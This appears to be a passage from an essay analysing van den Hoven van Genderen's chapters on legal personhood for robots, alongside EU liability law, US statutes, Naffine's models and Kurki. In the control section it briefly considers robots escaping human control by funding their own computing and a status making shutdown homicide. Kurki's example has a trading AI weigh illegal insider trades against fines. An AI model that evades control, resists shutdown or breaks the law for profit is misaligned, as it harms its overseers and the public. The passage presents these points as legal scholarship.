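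His alternative for a self-driving car is a "digital *peculium*", a sum of money built into the system to pay for accidents, similar to Italy's public fund for road accident victims. The same arrangement would solve the problem in the third row of the table. If the care robot had €4,000 set aside for orders outside its authority, the supplier could claim it, although the money would still belong to the care service.

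Van den Hoven van Genderen can reply that he never proposed what Pagallo rejects, since he asks only for a degree of legal personality. On the bundle view, a robot that concludes contracts and has a fund to cover its obligations under them already has a small part of legal personality. Much of the disagreement is then about what to call this arrangement. The rest is about ownership. Under Pagallo's scheme a human or a company owns the fund and the stairlift, while a robot that was an equal partner in the stronger sense would own them itself. The 2017 article gives no example in which a care robot would work better if it owned them.

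### The law in late 2026

European lawmakers have continued to treat AI as a product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. When judges decide whether a product was defective, they must consider the effects of its ability to keep learning after its sale. They may presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. In 2017 van den Hoven van Genderen doubted that carmakers would keep accepting liability for autonomous cars, given the cost. Under the directive, they can't exclude this liability by contract, even if they are unwilling to accept it.

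The directive would help the patient if the robot dropped him. It would not help with the stairlift, because the supplier's loss is purely financial and the directive covers only death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. That case still falls under national contract law.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault had caused damage through an AI system. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so that October, so each member state's own law still governs claims based on fault. While the proposal was pending, Novelli and colleagues named it as one of three measures that kept AI in the category of products. The other two, the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive, are enough to keep AI in that category.

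An expert group appointed by the Commission recommended other measures instead of electronic persons. Users of an autonomous system would be as accountable for harm it caused as for harm caused by a human. High-risk AI would be subject to strict liability, which does not depend on fault, and compulsory insurance. Systems would also have to keep logs. If the care robot had no record of why it ordered a stairlift, the missing log would count against its operator.

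Several US states have ruled out AI personhood by statute: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Their laws also exclude animals and parts of the natural environment. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would have gone further by declaring AI systems non-sentient, barring them from owning property or serving as company directors, and making their owners or users responsible for harm. Such laws rule out the last row of the table but not the first three, so a care service in Boise can still let a program do its ordering.

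American courts are unlikely to create electronic persons where legislatures have not. Novelli and colleagues cite Nadia Banteka's study of American decisions about artificial entities, in which the most common condition for personhood was a basis in statute (45 per cent), followed by the ability to sue and be sued (15 per cent). Banteka noticed that the second condition is circular, because an entity can usually sue only once it is a person.

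Recent scholarship mostly supports keeping humans and companies liable. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman argues that most legal systems could make AI a legal person, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. He would require traceable code, strict duties of oversight and financial security to cover possible harm. One of his options for the future is an "agency status" that would let systems in fields such as trading and logistics act for humans, but never in their own name. This is a more modest version of van den Hoven van Genderen's equal partner, without legal personhood.

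Novelli and colleagues are more open to graded legal statuses. They suggest that low-risk systems, such as virtual assistants, might receive limited legal autonomy, and that high-risk systems might need less. This would nearly reverse the order of candidates in the 2017 article, where the leading candidate for legal personality is a robot that eventually performs medical procedures.

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, find that the law treats AI as an object wherever it has ruled on the question. They think courts can probably handle today's liability and copyright cases on that basis. They expect more difficulty with some future systems, if people want to marry their companion robots, free them or leave them an inheritance. An insurer can pay for an unneeded stairlift, but if a man leaves his house to his care robot, a court will have to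 decide whether the robot can own it.

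## How does it differ from the Springer chapter of the same year?

Van den Hoven van Genderen published two chapters on robot personhood within eight weeks of each other. The first, "Do We Need New Legal Personhood in the Age of Robots and AI?", appeared in Springer's *Robotics, AI and the Future of Law* (Corrales, Fenwick and Forgó, 2018), which came out as an e-book on 2 November 2018. It is 41 pages long including references (pages 15 to 55), at least three pages longer than the Handbook chapter.

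In the Springer abstract, Van den Hoven van Genderen asks whether we need to give robots and AI entities "a kind of legal personhood" as they perform more and more activities with legal effect. He compares them with natural persons, companies and states, much as he did in the 2017 article. The Handbook title names the same subject but is not phrased as a question, and that difference is no evidence that he reached a different answer there.

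The section headings listed for *Robotics, AI and the Future of Law* suggest that he reused the plan of the 2017 article. Artificial legal persons, the autonomous robot and legal acts come in the same order, and both texts close with "Conclusion and steps into the future". The article's heading "Legal Subject or Legal object specialis?", about a special kind of legal object, has become "Legal Subject or Legal Object Specialist?", probably because of a spelling checker. Two sections are new. In one, he considers a criminal law for robots. In the other, about seven pages long, he applies three models of the legal person described by the Australian legal scholar Ngaire Naffine. In *Who are Law's Persons?*, Naffine (2003) had found that jurists were deeply divided over what a legal person is.

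No source confirms that the Handbook chapter uses Naffine or deals with punishment. The contents list of the *Research handbook on the law of artificial intelligence* includes a separate chapter on criminal law, by Pagallo and Serena Quattrocolo, so van den Hoven van Genderen may have left the subject to them. That is only a guess, and the Springer volume is a reason to doubt it, because his chapter there includes a section on liability even though Ioannis Revolidis and Alan Dahi wrote a separate chapter on robots' non-contractual liability.

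He returned to the subject in *Does Future Society Need Legal Personhood for Robots and AI?* (2019), a chapter in a book about AI in medical imaging. According to a note, he based it on unnamed earlier articles and presentations, and its abstract repeats much of the Springer abstract almost word for word. He must have added the quotation from the open letter in 2018, but the web references have access dates from May to December 2017, so he probably wrote much of the chapter before either 2018 chapter appeared. The order of publication is therefore a poor guide to how his views developed.

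| | 2017 article | Springer chapter | Handbook chapter | 2019 chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 sections, 32 notes | 41 pages, 10 sections | At most 38 pages | 150 notes |
| Criminal liability of robots | No section | Section on pages 34–35 | Unconfirmed | In the abstract |
| Naffine's models | Absent | Section on pages 35–42 | Unconfirmed | 24 notes cite Naffine |
| Consciousness or sentience | Only in passing | Consciousness, in the abstract | Unconfirmed | Both, in the abstract |

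### Free will, intelligence and consciousness

In the Springer abstract, Van den Hoven van Genderen lists free will, intelligence and consciousness as qualities that might explain why human beings are legal persons. He then compares humans with animals and future AI entities. He doesn't say in the abstract how much weight he gives each quality, but the 2017 article contains an earlier version of the argument about free will and intelligence.

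In that article, van den Hoven van Genderen bases legal responsibility on free will, writing that people are responsible for what they do because they are sovereign in their decisions. He cites Descartes, who held that we know our free will by experiencing it, and Aristotle, who believed that animals have it too. Neither idea would help a court, because a judge can't check whether a robot has free will if it is known by experience, and free will can't separate persons from things if animals have it. Van den Hoven van Genderen contrasts Aristotle with the German jurist Rudolf von Jhering, who thought that only human beings could have legal rights. But the passage he quotes to support this comes from Immanuel Kant's 1770 dissertation. It is about the limits of human knowledge and gives no reason to deny anyone rights.

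Free will is more relevant to blame than to the ability to hold rights, which even infants have. The same is true of intelligence, which van den Hoven van Genderen had limited to the kind a person needs to take part in society.

The main addition is consciousness. The 2017 article uses the word in a definition of the soul from the Catholic catechism but doesn't develop it. Whether consciousness matters depends on what the robot is supposed to do as a person. Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, separates three settings: protecting an AI for its own sake, holding it responsible, and letting it trade. He argues that an AI doesn't need to experience anything in order to trade. Contracting with it makes sense if a supplier can rely on it to change its later behavior because it has signed a contract. Kurki adds that a legal contract certainly doesn't require mental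 states, though a moral one might.

This supports van den Hoven van Genderen's view that a care robot's status should depend on its role. It also means his discussion of consciousness can't settle whether the robot may order groceries. That discussion would matter if someone proposed to protect the robot from its owner.

### The fear of losing control

Van den Hoven van Genderen also writes in the Springer abstract that people resist the idea because they expect legal personhood to increase the risk of losing control and of a "robot uprising". In his view, people are always afraid of technology getting out of hand and are convinced of their own superiority, so they want to stay in control.

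This explains a refusal but doesn't show that it is mistaken. Belief in human superiority may be a prejudice, but a fear of losing control can be correct whatever its psychological cause. The 2019 chapter cites people who took the danger seriously, including the mathematician I. J. Good, who predicted in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human would be able to design still better machines. Good called it the last invention that humanity need ever make, but only if it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

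How much legal personhood affects control over a robot depends on which rights come with it. If the law only let a care robot order groceries in its own name, its owner could still switch it off. A robot with its own money would be harder to control, since it could pay for electricity and computing without asking anyone. Kurki describes a much stronger status, in which nobody could own the robot and trying to shut it down would count as attempted homicide. Fear of losing control is a good reason to refuse robots that status, but it only weakly supports refusing them the power to order groceries.

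Van den Hoven van Genderen's safeguards (certification and a guardian who can take over) make sense only if human control is worth keeping. In the abstract of the 2019 chapter, he also asks whether a natural person must always be "in the loop", meaning that someone takes part in or approves the machine's decisions. A guardian who steps in after something has gone wrong has much looser control.

### Naffine's three legal persons

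Naffine's first model is the Cheshire Cat. Just as the cat in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* fades until only its grin is left, this kind of legal person has lost its body and mind and keeps only the ability to bear rights and duties. *Recognising personhood*, an introduction to a collection of articles on the subject, quotes Naffine's description of it as "pure, legal artifice". Gindis defends a similar definition in *Legal Personhood and the Firm*, going back to the original meaning of "person", a mask worn by an actor, and concluding that only the capacity to attract legal relations makes something a legal person.

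A robot can easily be a person of this kind. A legislature could give a care robot the right to be paid for its work and the duty to pay for what it breaks, without having to ask whether the robot understood either. But the legislature could do the same for a kettle. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, makes the same point with a self-driving car, a rock and a cat, none of which can be a legal subject until the law makes it one. The model therefore shows that robot personhood is possible but gives no reason to want it.

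The second model is the reasonable human creature. Here the legal person is a natural being defined by its humanity, which some jurists regard as God-given. "Reasonable" is misleading, because the phrase comes from an old English definition of murder in which the word meant "human", so a newborn baby or an adult in a coma qualifies.

A robot doesn't meet the model's requirements, however well it reasons. Van den Hoven van Genderen had already shown interest in cases that might blur the line between humans and machines, such as the film robot that alters its body so that it can die, and in the 2019 chapter he cites a project to link natural and artificial neurons. These cases are less difficult than they look, because a patient with artificial neurons is still human, and a machine with some living cells is still a machine unless people change what they mean by "human". Companies are harder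 to fit into the model because they are neither human nor alive. Anyone who accepts the model has to treat companies as fictions or as shorthand for the people behind them, and could then describe a robot's legal position in the same way.

The third model is the responsible subject, an intelligent being that can answer for what it does. Its personhood depends on having the necessary mental abilities. This is the only one of the three models in which a robot's abilities count, so it is the only one an engineer could help a robot satisfy. The model excludes infants, whom the law treats as persons, so it can't describe everyone who holds rights. It better describes who can make a contract or commit a crime.

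It is hard to decide what counts as a robot answering for an act. If taking account of rules and consequences is enough, as Kurki thinks it is for contracts, a care robot that checks its spending limit and cancels a mistaken order may already partly qualify. But if the robot must also understand why the mistake was wrong, we can't tell from its behavior whether it qualifies.

Van den Hoven van Genderen gives the Naffine analysis its own conclusion, on pages 41 and 42 of the Springer volume, but the abstract doesn't name a preferred model and mentions only the need for "a certain legal personhood". His other texts fit two different models. He treats legal personality as an artifice, like Naffine's Cheshire Cat, when he argues that lawmakers should grant a status because society needs it. But on Robohub he writes that a certified robot must understand moral and legal norms, which describes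 a responsible subject.

The two positions are compatible. A temple foundation has trustees who can understand things on its behalf, but a robot that acts without people must have the necessary abilities itself. On this reading, the first model defines a legal person and the third adds a condition for admitting robots. This is a reason to be careful about which robots become persons, but none of Naffine's models implies that society needs robots to be persons. For that, Van den Hoven van Genderen still has to rely on his argument from social need.

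Using the responsible subject as an entrance test raises a further problem. Naffine, who describes this model, also criticizes the law's preference for it. The person who "fares best in law", as *Recognising personhood* quotes Naffine, is an adult, rational, autonomous human who isn't pregnant. Others have often had fewer rights or less power to enforce them. Suppose a man with dementia has lost the right to sign contracts, and the robot in his flat has passed its certification. The robot may order a stairlift in its own name, but the man may not. *Recognising personhood* points out that international law now requires states to recognize the legal capacity of people with disabilities on an equal basis with others, and to support them in using it. A robot that helped the man make his own decision would fit that rule better than one that decided for him.

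### A criminal law for robots

The section on punishment in the Springer chapter is about a page long. The notes to the 2019 chapter give some idea of the material van den Hoven van Genderen uses for the same subject. He cites the utilitarians Bentham and Mill and an 1829 study of criminal trials of animals. He also quotes a rule from Exodus that a bull that gores someone to death must be stoned, but its owner is not responsible. Under the next verse, the owner is also responsible if the bull had gored before and the owner had ignored a warning. A modern version would punish a care service that kept using a robot after learning that it was dangerous.

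Stoning a dangerous bull removes it but doesn't deter other bulls, and punishment wouldn't deter most machines either. Kurki cites a case from the literature on robot crime in which an industrial robot at a Japanese motorcycle factory killed a maintenance worker in 1981. The worker had not shut the robot down properly, and it pushed him against other machinery. Punishing the robot would have been pointless because it could not take the threat of punishment into account.

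Kurki thinks punishment could make sense for an AI that can take the penalty into account. He gives the example of a program that trades shares for profit and considers insider trading. Suppose an illegal trade would earn €100,000 and the program has a 20 per cent chance of being caught. A fine of €300,000 would have an expected cost of €60,000, so the trade would still be profitable. Doubling the fine would raise the expected cost to €120,000 and make the trade unprofitable. For this to work, the program needs only a goal and the ability to calculate, not fear or guilt. If it couldn't pay a fine, the authorities could threaten to disable it, which would also prevent it from reaching its goal.

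Kurki responds to the objection that the owner could be fined instead. He says that programmers can't always predict what a learning system will do, and that they can still be liable if they deliberately build a criminal one. He also thinks owners might benefit from the robot's liability, since a robot that ignores the law may act against them too. But an owner who faces the €600,000 fine has a strong reason to change the program or stop using it. Disabling the program may also be a weak threat if a hundred copies are pursuing the same goal, because losing one would hardly matter.

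Criminal liability therefore gives van den Hoven van Genderen less support than it might seem to. It would require the robot to have duties, but not the right to own anything or make contracts. Kurki compares this to the criminal liability of slaves in the American South. A robot with that status would be far from the "equal partner" described in the Robohub post.

### Sentience and the Chinese room

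Van den Hoven van Genderen begins the 2019 chapter by asking whether autonomous robots will need some legal capacity if they become sentient, a question that isn't in the Springer abstract. He also asks whether AI could be sentient as humans are, or will always be like the subject in the Chinese room, a thought experiment the philosopher John Searle devised in 1980. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written instructions for answering Chinese messages. His answers seem fluent to the people outside, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that a computer could likewise process language without understanding it.

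The thought experiment is a poor test of sentience, because the man in the room is sentient even though he doesn't understand Chinese. A robot could similarly feel pain without understanding a contract, as a dog does, or handle contracts reliably without feeling anything. The Chinese room is relevant to another question in the abstract, whether robots must understand the legal consequences of their actions. Kurki's answer about contracts would apply here too, since a supplier needs a customer that keeps its agreements, whatever the customer understands or feels.

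Sentience would be a separate reason to give robots rights, one that van den Hoven van Genderen's test of social need leaves out. A robot that could suffer would have a claim to protection even if nobody needed it to sign anything, but protecting it would not have to make it a person. Kurki imagines a "Robot Welfare Act" that forbids cruelty to household robots because people think they feel pain. Owners could still sell their robots under such a law, and Kurki doubts that it would make the robots legal persons, since animals have similar protection and are not persons.

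Lawmakers may also have to decide before anyone knows whether a robot is sentient. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* treats this uncertainty as permanent and proposes limited legal personhood as a precaution against serious harm, without waiting for proof of consciousness. If a robot might suffer, the most obvious precaution is a rule against cruelty, which would protect it without giving it legal powers such as holding a bank account.
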